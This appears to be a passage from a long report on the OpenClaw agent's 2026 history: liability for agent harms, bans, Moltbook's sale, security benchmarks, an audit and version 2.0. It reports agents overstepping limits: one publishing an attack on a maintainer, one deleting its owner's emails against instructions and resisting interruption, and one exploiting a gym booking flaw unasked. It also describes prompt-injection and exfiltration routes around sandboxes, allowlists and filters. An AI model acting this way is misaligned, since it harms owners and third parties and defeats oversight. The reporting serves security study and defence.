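Yue bore the loss herself and accepted the blame, and she could easily have limited the agent's access. Yet she studies this kind of failure for a living and still relied on a chat instruction to restrain the agent. If an expert can make that mistake after weeks of testing, ordinary owners can hardly be expected to avoid it. The project therefore shares some responsibility, particularly if an urgent message from the owner's phone couldn't interrupt a run.

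In Shambaugh's case, the agent's owner is mainly responsible, whether or not the owner ordered the attack. The owner chose to let an agent write to strangers in public, told it not to ask and left it running after the harm was obvious. In a GitHub comment, the agent's account said that any guidance from the owner had come only after the attack. That is a reason to blame the owner more, although the account argued that it made the owner less to blame. The same comment claimed that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against taking the comment too seriously.

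The model providers' share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Shambaugh claims that a chatbot on a company's own website would refuse to write such a post, but he doesn't report testing this. The owner switched between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and nobody has established which model wrote the attack.

Luo was responsible for giving his agent an instruction with almost no limits, but the effects on him were mild. His agent had nothing to do with June Chong's profile. The questions in her case are who uploaded her photographs and whether Nectar AI should have checked before publishing them.

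A stranger who deceives an agent is to blame like any other fraudster. The owner is also responsible for putting an agent with full shell access in a chat where strangers can write to it. In the Northeastern study, this exposure was the purpose of the experiment, but some private owners did the same for convenience.

Shambaugh has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make their owners liable, let others trace an agent to its owner, and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules could have helped him identify the owner of the agent that attacked him. Moltbook required only an unverified X account, and anyone could run OpenClaw without registering, so he could not find the owner, who eventually wrote to him but remained anonymous.

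## February to September 2026: how companies and governments responded

Employers were the first large organisations to restrict OpenClaw. By 8 February, three South Korean internet companies had told their staff not to use it at work: Naver, which runs the country's main search engine; Kakao, which runs its main messaging app; and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace known abroad as Karrot. According to Financial News (2026), Korean companies had not formally announced a ban on a particular AI tool since early 2025, when many countries restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

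### Bans at work

Kakao said it was acting "to protect the company's information assets", and its notice covered the internal network and work devices. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to "incidents of data exposure". Kakao's statement mentions no incident, so the summary may have mixed general news about OpenClaw with the companies' own reasons. Many such stories appeared in the two weeks before the bans, including reports of open control panels and malicious skills on ClawHub.

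Meta seems to have banned OpenClaw too, but the evidence is weaker. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), dated 16 February and also summarised by AI, names Meta among several large technology companies that banned it for fear of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. If that is right, the ban came in the same month that Summer Yue, a director at Meta, lost hundreds of emails to her own agent.

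Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, explained the appeal of OpenClaw to Fortune (2026): "The only rule is that it has no rules." Users can customise it however they like, so a company's security team has no single product to assess. Two employees' instances may have different skills, permissions and models.

A ban like Kakao's can keep OpenClaw off an office laptop, where it could read every file the employee can open, but it does much less to stop the employee from running it on a Mac mini at home. If the employee connects a work mailbox to that machine, the agent can read company email, and the company can prevent this only by controlling which programs may connect to its accounts. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a French guide for heads of security, assumes that employees may adopt OpenClaw even without their security chief's approval,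 and advises on safer ways to run it.

Only the companies know how many instances their bans removed. The bans had no obvious effect outside their offices. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use kept growing despite the warnings. Asia Business Daily covered both the bans and users who praised the agent's usefulness, and quoted the view that "we need to build and test as much as we can".

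### OpenAI hires Steinberger

On 14 February Steinberger announced on his blog that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Altman confirmed the news on X the next day and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting the project.

Steinberger wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that this didn't excite him after 13 years on his previous one. He had spent the week before in San Francisco talking to the major AI companies, which showed him unreleased research. His next aim was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would need a broader change, much more thought about safety, and access to the latest models.

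This was a different audience from the one Steinberger had in mind a few weeks earlier, when he told newcomers who asked what a terminal was that they shouldn't be using OpenClaw. The project's defences mostly rely on the owner to turn on a sandbox, restrict the agent's tools and choose who may write to it. Someone who has never opened a terminal is unlikely to do any of that, so they need an agent with safe default settings. Steinberger's post gave no design or timetable for one.

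Altman had commercial reasons for hiring Steinberger. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports that Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, and called the future "extremely multi-agent". OpenAI did not need to buy OpenClaw, because its MIT licence lets anyone, including OpenAI's competitors, use and change the code for free.

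The licence is also the best reason to believe Steinberger's promise that OpenClaw would "stay open and independent". If the foundation began to favour OpenAI, other developers could copy the code and continue developing it themselves. They would still have to persuade owners to switch, without ClawHub or the project's name.

The arrangement leaves OpenAI with influence, because the company sponsored the project before the announcement, now employs its founder, and has agreed to let him spend time on OpenClaw. Steinberger didn't say in his post who would run the foundation or how it would settle a conflict between the project's interests and OpenAI's. He said he wanted OpenClaw to support more models and companies, and the project has kept to that so far. Owners could still run it on Claude or DeepSeek after the move, and by the end of August the OpenClaw Foundation was announcing new versions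 under its own name.

### Meta buys Moltbook

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, after Axios broke the story. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta didn't disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to start on 16 March at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit led by Alexandr Wang.

Meta's public statement praised the founders' approach of "connecting agents through an always-on directory". Fortune (2026) quotes the company as hoping the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". In an internal post quoted by The Decoder, Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote that Moltbook had given agents a way to verify their identity, and that this "establishes a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

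Such a registry could be useful. If one person's agent books a table with a restaurant's agent, each needs some assurance of who the other acts for. But Shah's description overstated what Moltbook offered, since the only tie between an agent and its owner was a tweet from an X account, which anybody could create.

TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that when Meta bought Moltbook, the site claimed roughly 2.8 million agents and more than 13 million comments on some 2 million posts in almost 19,000 submolts. Three months later, owners had verified only 7% of the registered agents. Meta had bought a team and an idea for a registry, but most of the accounts in it had no known owner. Before the purchase, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he didn't find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though the people sneaking in to pose as bots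 amused him.

### Who answers for an agent's posts

Meta changed Moltbook's rules within a week. According to a user's summary on X, quoted by Tsai (2026), Moltbook had cancelled every agent's key, and owners had to accept new terms and pass a check that they were human to get a new one. Moltbook also expanded its list of restricted content. Digital Today cites a Business Insider report on the new terms from 16 March, the day Schlicht and Parr were due to start at Meta.

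Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook replaced five simple rules with a detailed legal document, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. Under its most prominent clause, in bold capitals, agents have no legal standing to use the site and users are "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* reports that this applies regardless of how much the owner controls or supervises the agent, and whether or not the owner intended or knew about its actions. Users must be at least 13 or have a parent's permission. The terms also warn them not to rely on AI-generated content for important decisions.

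According to Financial Express, the old terms leaned towards holding the agents themselves responsible. That would have been little use to anyone harmed by a post, because an agent has no money and no court can summon it. Under the new terms, an owner like Rathbun's could not avoid responsibility by saying that the agent wrote the post and nobody read it first.

Tech Policy Press asks who is liable when a prompt injection makes an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. It argues that people who gave OpenClaw access to their accounts made a reasonable choice and never consented to hidden instructions. Under Moltbook's new terms, the owner would be responsible for the agent's actions if the injection came from a Moltbook post.

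There is a case for making owners solely responsible, since only they can decide what their agents can access. But Moltbook also shaped what agents did. Its checklist had instructions for when to visit and what to do there, and its feed exposed them to text from strangers. Under the terms, an owner who set up an agent exactly as the site instructed would still be solely responsible for the result. The terms are an agreement between the site and its users, so they don't settle what a third party such as Shambaugh could claim in court.

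The rules partly met Shambaugh's February call for owners to be liable and for platforms to make agents traceable. But owners still signed up through X instead of Meta's own accounts, and checking that an owner is human doesn't reveal who they are.

The reset is one of the few measures in this period that may have had an effect outsiders could see. The number of registered agents rose from about 1.6 million to 2.8 million in the five weeks before the purchase, but by only about 100,000 in the three months after it. A human check should stop bulk registration. But interest in the site was also fading, and the counter doesn't show how many agents were still posting.

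### China's warnings and subsidies

Chinese users took up OpenClaw so quickly that running an agent became known as "raising lobsters". China's industry ministry responded with a warning in February. According to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*, the ministry urged users to check whether their instances were exposed and to protect them with strong logins, but did not ban the software.

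In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Several had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Some employees were not allowed to use it on office computers or on personal phones connected to the office network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

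Other notices only required approval in advance, so headlines that China had banned OpenClaw from government computers were too simple. The details come from people who asked not to be named, and the ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies did not immediately reply to questions.

Around the same time, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in its offices over potential security risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* and TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*.

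| Body | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies, state-owned companies and banks | Bans for some staff, prior approval for others | Orders to employees |
| National Vulnerability Database, run by the industry ministry | List of safe and prohibited practices | Advice |
| National computer emergency response team | Warning about prompt injection, leaked keys and mistaken deletions | Advice |
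| People's Bank of China | Call for "prudent, safe and orderly" use of AI in finance | General appeal |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Trials of standards for trustworthy agents, from late March | Planned |
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications | Draft, open for comment |

Much of the vulnerability database's advice addressed faults that researchers had already documented. It told users to run only the latest official version, keep the gateway off the internet as far as possible and give the agent minimal permissions. It also told them not to run the agent from an administrator account, switch off logging or install skill packs that required a password. ClawHavoc had used a password-protected archive to hide its Windows malware from scanners.

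It also warned that connecting messaging apps was risky, because this could give excessive power to read, change and delete files. That advice is difficult to follow, because most people use OpenClaw by sending it instructions through a messaging app. Meanwhile, Tencent was building OpenClaw features into WeChat and QQ, two of China's most widely used messaging apps.

The Straits Times reported that several local governments, including Shenzhen and Wuxi, had announced subsidies worth millions of yuan for companies building on OpenClaw. The subsidies went to private developers in cities that wanted a new industry, while the notices protected computers that held state data. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the AI companies Moonshot and MiniMax all released compatible tools or versions of their own, and Z.ai announced services based on it.

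Beijing was probably concerned about more than OpenClaw's security. The Straits Times links the notices to Xi Jinping's view of data as central to national security, and to the Communist Party's earlier campaign against internet companies such as Alibaba, which had collected so much data that the party saw them as a threat. On this reading, a safer OpenClaw would not have removed Beijing's concern, because the agent would still have had broad access to data on official computers.

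The notices probably led state offices to remove instances, since a manager at a state bank can order a check of its computers. There is less evidence that they had an effect elsewhere. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said that Chinese regulators usually react to new technology with extraordinary speed, but that the adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was "still outpacing them". Investors weren't put off either. MiniMax's share price had risen nearly 640% since its stock market listing, partly because of the craze.

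The Censys scan at the end of March found far fewer exposed instances worldwide than at the February peak. China's advice to keep gateways off the internet may have contributed, but so may OpenClaw's fixes and many owners abandoning the agent after trying it.

### Commercial versions

Companies began selling easier versions of OpenClaw while researchers were still reporting its worst flaws. Kris Marszalek bought the domain AI.com for $70 million and advertised it in a Super Bowl commercial that Willison (2026) found extremely vague. Marszalek called the product the first "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" and said it needed no technical skills. When Willison looked in mid-February, visitors could only reserve a username, and he wrote that it "looks like vaporware to me".

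The Straits Times reported that the Chinese versions could be installed with one click. This removed an obstacle that had kept some beginners away from a program they couldn't run safely. A company that hosts the agent could also make it safer by choosing the network settings and installing updates for every customer at once. This would avoid the two most common faults of privately run gateways, exposure to the internet and out-of-date software. But the customer has to trust that company with the agent's files and passwords.

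Easier installation does not protect against prompt injection. A hosted agent that can read its owner's email and send messages still meets all the conditions of the lethal trifecta, whoever runs the server.

Microsoft's position changed the most. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus, and the company warned about running it on business workstations. By May, a Microsoft team called Project Lobster was testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw, inside the company. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the danger to a business came from employees installing an agent that nobody else supervised, and a company that builds its own version can decide which files and accounts the agent may use. ClawPilot was still an internal test, so it was not yet clear whether Microsoft had solved the problems that worried Nadella.

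NanoClaw, a smaller competitor aimed partly at businesses, runs agents inside containers, a kind of sandbox. This isolation is built in, whereas OpenClaw left owners to turn a sandbox on. NanoClaw also has less code exposed to attackers. A container would have protected the tax returns and photographs on a family laptop from a malicious skill, but it would not have saved Yue's emails, because her agent deleted them through an account she had connected herself.

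## March to September 2026: security tests, an outside audit and version 2.0

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five one-click Chinese products built on it. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw and Tencent's QClaw run on the owner's computer. MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw run in the cloud, and Moonshot's KimiClaw can use either a cloud instance or a gateway the owner already has.

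The cases fall into 13 categories based on MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The categories follow the stages of a break-in, from gathering information to sending out stolen data and damaging the system. The cases largely test whether an agent will carry out a harmful instruction. They therefore show what an attacker could do once an instruction reaches the agent, for instance through a prompt injection, but not how hard it is to get one there.

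| Agent | Successful attacks, all categories | Without reconnaissance and discovery |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw | 54.9% | 46% |
| AutoClaw | 49.5% | 41% |
| KimiClaw | 40.8% | 31% |
| ArkClaw | 29.6% | 20% |
| OpenClaw | 19.4% | 9% |
| MaxClaw | 16.0% | 7% |

The last column, recalculated from the paper's rates for each category, leaves out reconnaissance and discovery, in which an attacker looks around without taking or changing anything. These two categories contained 43 of the cases and 26 of the 40 successful attacks on OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues found that agents often treated such requests as ordinary troubleshooting, which can be reasonable, since an owner whose network is down might also ask for a list of connections. The researchers count these cases as weaknesses because they prepare for later steps, but a list of connections does no damage unless a later step succeeds.

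QClaw did worst on the attacks that could harm its owner most, carrying out 12 of 14 attempts to get at credentials and 12 of 15 attempts to send data out. Tencent had surrounded it with sandbox technology from its PC security software to keep outside threats away from the core system. This kind of sandbox does little to stop an instruction that reaches the agent through its normal channels.

The researchers report just over 1,200 test runs, or about one per case for each agent. A model can respond differently to the same request, so small gaps mean little, including the difference of seven successful attacks between OpenClaw and MaxClaw.

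### The model or the software around it

These results don't isolate the effect of the software, because the agents ran on different models. OpenClaw's 19.4% comes from a run on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, while QClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on Zhipu's GLM-4.6V.

Wang and colleagues also ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, the model in KimiClaw, which allows one comparison where only the model changes and another where only the software changes. The table shows four categories that they discuss in detail.

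| Category | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting credentials | 0% | 29% | 14% |
| Sending data out | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Preparing tools for an attack | 0% | 14% | 57% |
| Moving to other machines | 8% | 8% | 67% |
| All four (55 cases) | 2% | 18% | 33% |

Changing the model added nine successful attacks and changing the software added another eight, so the two mattered about equally in these categories. The software change increased some risks and reduced others. KimiClaw was much more likely to fetch tools and connect to other machines, which the researchers attribute to software that carries out longer chains of steps with fewer limits. It was less likely to reveal credentials or send data out. The researchers probably chose these categories because the contrasts were large, so the even split may not hold for the other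 150 cases.

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compared the two more systematically, with five models on three platforms. They liken an agent to a computer, with the gateway as the operating system, skills as installed applications and the model's context as a program's working memory. Engineers spent decades adding protections to each of these parts of a computer. One program normally can't read another's memory, and the system doesn't treat the text of a document as a command. OpenClaw has no such separation within the model's context, or between a skill and the agent's powers.

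The researchers wrote 406 tasks covering attacks through skills and plugins, attacks on memory and settings files, leaks to outside services, and prompt injection. Before each task, they placed fake credentials with unique markers in the agent's workspace. They then let the agent work in a copy of the real platform and used software to search nine output channels for the markers. Most earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, ran the model inside a simpler program written for the test, with no skill loader, lasting memory or scheduler to attack.

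Attacks succeeded in 20% to 70% of tasks, depending on the combination of model and platform. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 70%, but this fell to 22% on SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences. Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude therefore helped about as much as moving GPT-5.4 to SeClaw, and doing both helped hardly any more. The model's share of the risk is not fixed, because a stronger model and stricter software stop some of the same attacks.

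Malicious plugins were an exception. A plugin is code that loads into the gateway's own process, so it runs regardless of what the model would have refused. These attacks succeeded every time with all five models on every platform without added protection.

The 70% success rate counts leaks through any of nine channels, including the agent's own reply and the gateway's log, so a success doesn't always mean an attacker received the secret. A secret in a log on the owner's disk is less serious than one in an attacker's inbox. On the other hand, the tasks were fixed, while a real attacker can keep rewording an attack, as VeriGrey did.

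### What the defences cost

SeClaw has eight of the eleven defences that Niu and colleagues list, but part of its improvement comes from having fewer features. It exposes fewer settings for an attacker to change, and it can't load plugins bundled with a skill, which blocks attacks through those plugins but also prevents owners from using skills that need them. Most of the small gain with Google's Gemini 3 Flash came from the missing features. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw than elsewhere against prompt injection and attacks on stored files, so an owner can't assume that a defence tested with one model will work with another.

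NVIDIA's NemoClaw, the third platform in the study, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a list of sites it may contact. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the software intercepts requests to any other site and the owner decides whether to allow them. This could stop an injected instruction from making the agent send files to an unknown server. However, an agent researching a topic across thirty new sites could interrupt the owner with thirty requests for approval.

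The list also has gaps that follow from its purpose. Its default entries include GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open an account. If the list restricts only which services the agent can contact, an attacker could still collect stolen data through an account on either one.

As a simpler defence, KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the names of protected system files. This may explain why KimiClaw leaked fewer credentials than OpenClaw did with the same model. But the filter also blocks an owner's innocent questions about those files, and an attacker can rephrase a request or put it in an email, which the filter on the owner's messages wouldn't check. Wang and colleagues doubt that lists of forbidden words can stop disguised requests.

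### What an owner can switch on

OpenClaw itself offers several protections, though an owner has to know which attack each of them addresses.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it can't stop | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing codes | Messages from strangers | Hostile text in emails, web pages and skills | On since January 2026 |
| Approval prompts | Commands the owner recognises as wrong | Harmful commands that look routine | Off in the May documentation |
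| Allowlists | Senders, commands or sites not on the list | Misuse of anything on the list | Depends on the list |
| Sandbox | Access to files outside it | Misuse of connected accounts | Off |
| Separate account or machine | Access to the owner's personal files and logins | Misuse of whatever the owner connects to it | Owner's choice |

According to OpenClaw Academy's third-party guide *How to Secure Your OpenClaw Agent*, a stranger who messages an agent gets a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent will deal with that person. The owner can instead accept only people on a list, accept everyone or ignore all private messages. The security company AISLE reports that OpenClaw adopted pairing in January and was open by default before then. Pairing guards against strangers who message the agent directly, the simplest case in the *Agents of Chaos* study, but it would not stop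 someone using an approved friend's hijacked account.

Of the items in the table, only approval prompts let a person check the model's command before it runs. In its May documentation, OpenClaw said that commands on the owner's machine run without prompts by default, and called this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The argument is that an owner who trusts the agent doesn't want to confirm every step. That is true of most steps, but without prompts, an instruction hidden in a web page can lead the agent to run a command that nobody has seen.

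When owners turn the prompts on, each approval covers only one exact command and, as far as OpenClaw can tell, the files it names. Many programs load more files while they run, and the approval doesn't cover all of those. The project later added an automatic mode, which its blog describes as opt-in. This mode first checks each command against a set of rules. Low-risk commands outside the rules then get a review, and people still take part in the decisions.

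A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but not what the agent does through a service it is allowed to contact. TechSpot reports that an Australian man asked an AI assistant to book a gym class, and the assistant found a flaw in the booking software and used it to jump the queue without being asked. It did this through the gym's website, outside any sandbox on his machine.

Giving an agent its own accounts is a simple way to limit what it can reach. An agent with its own email address sees only what people send or forward to it, while one logged in to the owner's main mailbox can read years of email and reset passwords at other services. The OpenClaw documentation recommends separate operating-system accounts or separate machines for people who don't trust one another.

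OpenClaw also has a command that checks an installation for risky settings, such as a gateway that accepts connections without a login. OpenClaw advises owners who get a long list of warnings to first limit who can message an agent that has tools, then restrict the tools and the sandbox. That order makes sense for an agent in a public chat, but an owner whose agent reads their email and already talks only to them has more to gain from restricting the tools and the sandbox.

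### The Trail of Bits audit

By spring the project was receiving more security reports than it could comfortably handle. Niu and colleagues reported over 130 OpenClaw flaws with CVE numbers in 2026 alone. OpenClaw complained in a blog post that reports labelled more serious were more likely to be nonsense. At the time, GitHub showed 109 reports marked critical, of which the project had closed 95 as invalid and published 14. Some people had reported the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although running commands is its purpose.

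Both numbers can be right, because the project had many real flaws and also received many bad reports. The project separates the two using a written trust model, which sets out the behaviour it expects and the boundaries that matter. Running commands without approval is expected under that model, so the project doesn't count it as a flaw, however much it matters to an owner.

Trail of Bits, a US security company, then audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI pays for security work on open-source software. AI models search the code for flaws, and OpenAI says that engineers review the findings before they reach a project's volunteers. The review was meant to spare maintainers the kind of flood of reports that OpenClaw had complained about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes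 across 19 projects in its first week.

OpenClaw confirmed on its blog that it had completed the audit. The detailed figures are second-hand, from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary, dated 21 September, of the project's post. According to this summary, the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The project had fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a release with long-term support for owners who prefer fewer changes.

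The most instructive finding was that permissions repeatedly failed to follow a request through several steps. Suppose an owner lets a colleague ask the agent about a shared calendar but not run commands. The colleague asks for a summary of next week's meetings, and the gateway checks and allows the request. The agent then hands part of the work to a second agent or a scheduled job. If that step runs with the agent's own rights, which are much the same as the owner's, the colleague's limits no longer apply. A carefully worded request could then lead to a command that the gateway would have refused if the colleague had asked directly.

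Other flaws also came from a gap between the check and the action. The software sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another. In other cases it checked one resource and then used a different one. In long tasks, a permission that was valid at the start might no longer be valid an hour later. According to ClawBeat, the project concluded that it should check permissions again while a task is running, so that withdrawing someone's access takes effect at once. Ordinary programs have long had faults like these, but they are more likely in an agent because the model decides during the run how many steps to take and which tools to use.

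OpenAI sponsors OpenClaw and employs its founder, so the audit wasn't fully independent of the project's backers. The number of flaws it found is some reassurance that the auditors looked hard. A larger limitation is that this kind of audit looks for places where the software breaks its own rules, so it doesn't count settings that are off by design.

### Version 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August as version 2026.8.1, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). It was one of the two releases with fixes for the audit's findings. In its announcement, OpenClaw said that 933 people had contributed and that the release contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. The team had published 106 releases in 230 days, then none for nearly seven weeks. So much new code also meant many new places where flaws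 could occur.

The main aim of version 2.0 was to make it easier to get started. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes a set-up program that searches the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys, and tests the chosen one before saving it. The program also blocks any network installation that would expose the gateway without a login, the mistake that left control panels open in January. This is one of the clearest improvements because it protects owners who don't know about the problem.

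Local models also became easier to install. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that a local set-up uses Google's Gemma 4 by default on machines with enough memory. Steinberger had earlier warned owners against using weak local models.

Version 2.0 also let several people work with the same agent in shared sessions. The owner or an administrator can decide whether a guest may read, suggest changes or take part directly. The project says these controls are not a security boundary and, according to ETV Bharat, considers 2.0 ready for a single person or team but not for a product that serves separate customers. An "incognito" mode keeps a conversation out of the usual transcript and memory files, but the model provider still receives every message.

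The sandbox stayed off by default, according to TechSpot, although the release added approvals that expire and masked requests for credentials. The project didn't discuss the sandbox in its announcement. The most ambitious example there is an agent that finds a receipt in the owner's email to answer his brother's question, then sends the reply by iMessage. A sandbox would do little to make that agent safer, because it would still meet all the conditions of the lethal trifecta. A simpler example, an agent that watches for emails from a school and alerts the owner on Telegram, would be much safer if the owner gave it no other tools.

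Unlike OpenClaw, NanoClaw runs its agent in a container by default. The agent therefore can't simply open a document elsewhere on the computer, an ability that helped make OpenClaw useful. Neither benchmark included NanoClaw, so there is no measured attack rate to compare with OpenClaw's.

Stored secrets are a less clear case. Tenable, a security company, found them in plain text early in 2026. The August version of OpenClaw's *Secrets management* guide offers a shared store for secrets, and references that point to a key stored elsewhere so that the key "need not" sit in the settings file. Both are optional, so an older installation may still have its keys in plain text. OpenClaw warned in May that the references don't isolate anything. If a readable copy of a key remains on the disk, the agent can find it with its ordinary file tools. Version 2.0 created another readable copy of private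 data, because its browser app saves part of the recent transcript unencrypted in the browser profile to start faster.

The update moved conversations into a database, and Help Net Security notes that conversations started after the move don't appear if the owner returns to an older version. That gives cautious owners a reason to wait, but staying on a version without the audit fixes leaves known flaws open.

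The sandbox default doesn't appear to have changed in the weeks after 2.0. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of one user's blog post from October, describes a test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's security check rated the disabled sandbox critical because the agent also had access to the web. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one installation and the summary names two different models. But it agrees with TechSpot's report and with documentation that never presented the workspace as a barrier.

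## By December 2026: how closely the agents were supervised and how much harm was recorded

Nobody outside the project knows how many people were still running OpenClaw at the end of 2026. The OpenClaw Foundation could probably make the best estimate, because installed copies contact it daily to check for updates. The figures in circulation come from other sources and don't measure how many people were running it.

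### What the usage figures count

The largest numbers are download counts. The Information reported more than 400,000 downloads in one day, close to a record of 500,000 set earlier that month. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), an AI-generated summary from August, gives 4.7 million in a single week. npm counts a download whenever a computer fetches the package, including for an update or an automated test, so this is not a count of people, as the title implies. At the pace of releases in the first half of the year, an owner who installed every new version would have downloaded the program about three times a week.

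Traffic to language models is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ranked OpenClaw seventh in the world by daily use in late November. The ten models that OpenClaw used most there had processed nearly 12 trillion tokens that month. The number of owners can't be worked out from this total, because some use far more than others. About 15,000 people could account for the traffic if everybody used as much as Federico Viticci did in January, but it would take about 1.6 million if everybody ran only heartbeats in fresh sessions. The total also excludes owners who connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, or run a model at home.

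OpenRouter's list is more useful for seeing which models people chose. More than half of the traffic went to a preview model from the Chinese company StepFun, and the other nine models came from MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and NVIDIA. Six of the ten were "Flash" versions, which are built for speed and low cost and tend to resist prompt injection less well than larger versions. The list overrepresents owners who want low prices, since people with an Anthropic or OpenAI account have less need of OpenRouter.

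The best-supported count of exposed instances is eight months old. CyberDesserts reported 63,070 live instances from a Censys scan on 31 March. Most of those machines also accepted remote logins over SSH and about half ran a web server, so many were probably rented servers rather than family laptops.

In an interview at the RSAC security conference that spring, reposted by Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys live and found almost half a million instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. That is about eight times the count above, which also uses Censys data, so the gap probably comes from a looser search, as SecurityScorecard's higher counts probably did. Maor also recalled about 6,300 instances in the first week, far below the 21,639 that Censys published for 31 January, so his three figures are a poor guide to growth. His count and the earlier one both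 predate version 2.0, which blocks the riskiest network set-up, so neither shows how many gateways were open in December.

The totals Moltbook publishes hardly changed after the spring. On 6 June the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which owners had verified 206,839. By 1 October the figures were 2.92 million and 214,000, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame. Any account that a person or a script has created counts as a registered agent, even if it has never posted. Verification shows that somebody claimed the account, but not that the agent still runs.

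De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, roughly 6% of the accounts ever registered. These agents had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The count probably includes agents that posted for only one weekend in February. The paper found that activity on the site follows many of the statistical patterns of human forums, with a few accounts doing most of the posting and interest in each post fading over time, though a forum full of scripts could produce the same patterns.

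In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, compared with 6% during the viral phase. Posts with terms related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and references to the lobster religion fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. Posts about building agents rose to 27.6%, and the most popular titles in September were about matters such as approvals that should expire. Moltbook had over 33,000 submolts by then, but 80% of the recent posts were in m/general. The forum was still busy, but a handful of automated accounts may have produced most of the activity.

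### Acting unprompted and going unwatched

Acting without a prompt is different from acting without supervision: an owner can check everything an unprompted agent sends, or give an agent a direct order and see none of the steps it takes. The timing study that labelled 15.3% of classifiable Moltbook accounts autonomous was designed to detect whether a timer or a person had triggered the posts, and could not detect whether the owner read them. Exame points out that a 30-minute routine keeps an account busy without a command for each action, but its operator can still choose the goals and subjects.

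The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently acted without anyone prompting or watching it. Summer Yue had given her agent its task, and by the end she could see that it was going wrong, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

The most extensive evidence on ordinary owners comes from what they wrote online. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April that mentioned OpenClaw or an earlier name. They used language models to pick out first-hand accounts and label what each author cared about, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the author got what they wanted, leaving 73,093 posts.

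Under 3% of those posts were mainly about approvals and other points where a person steps in, while about 13% were about the agent's resource use and cost. Many posts also described a result, and the people who wrote them were much happier with what the agent delivered than with the work of running it.

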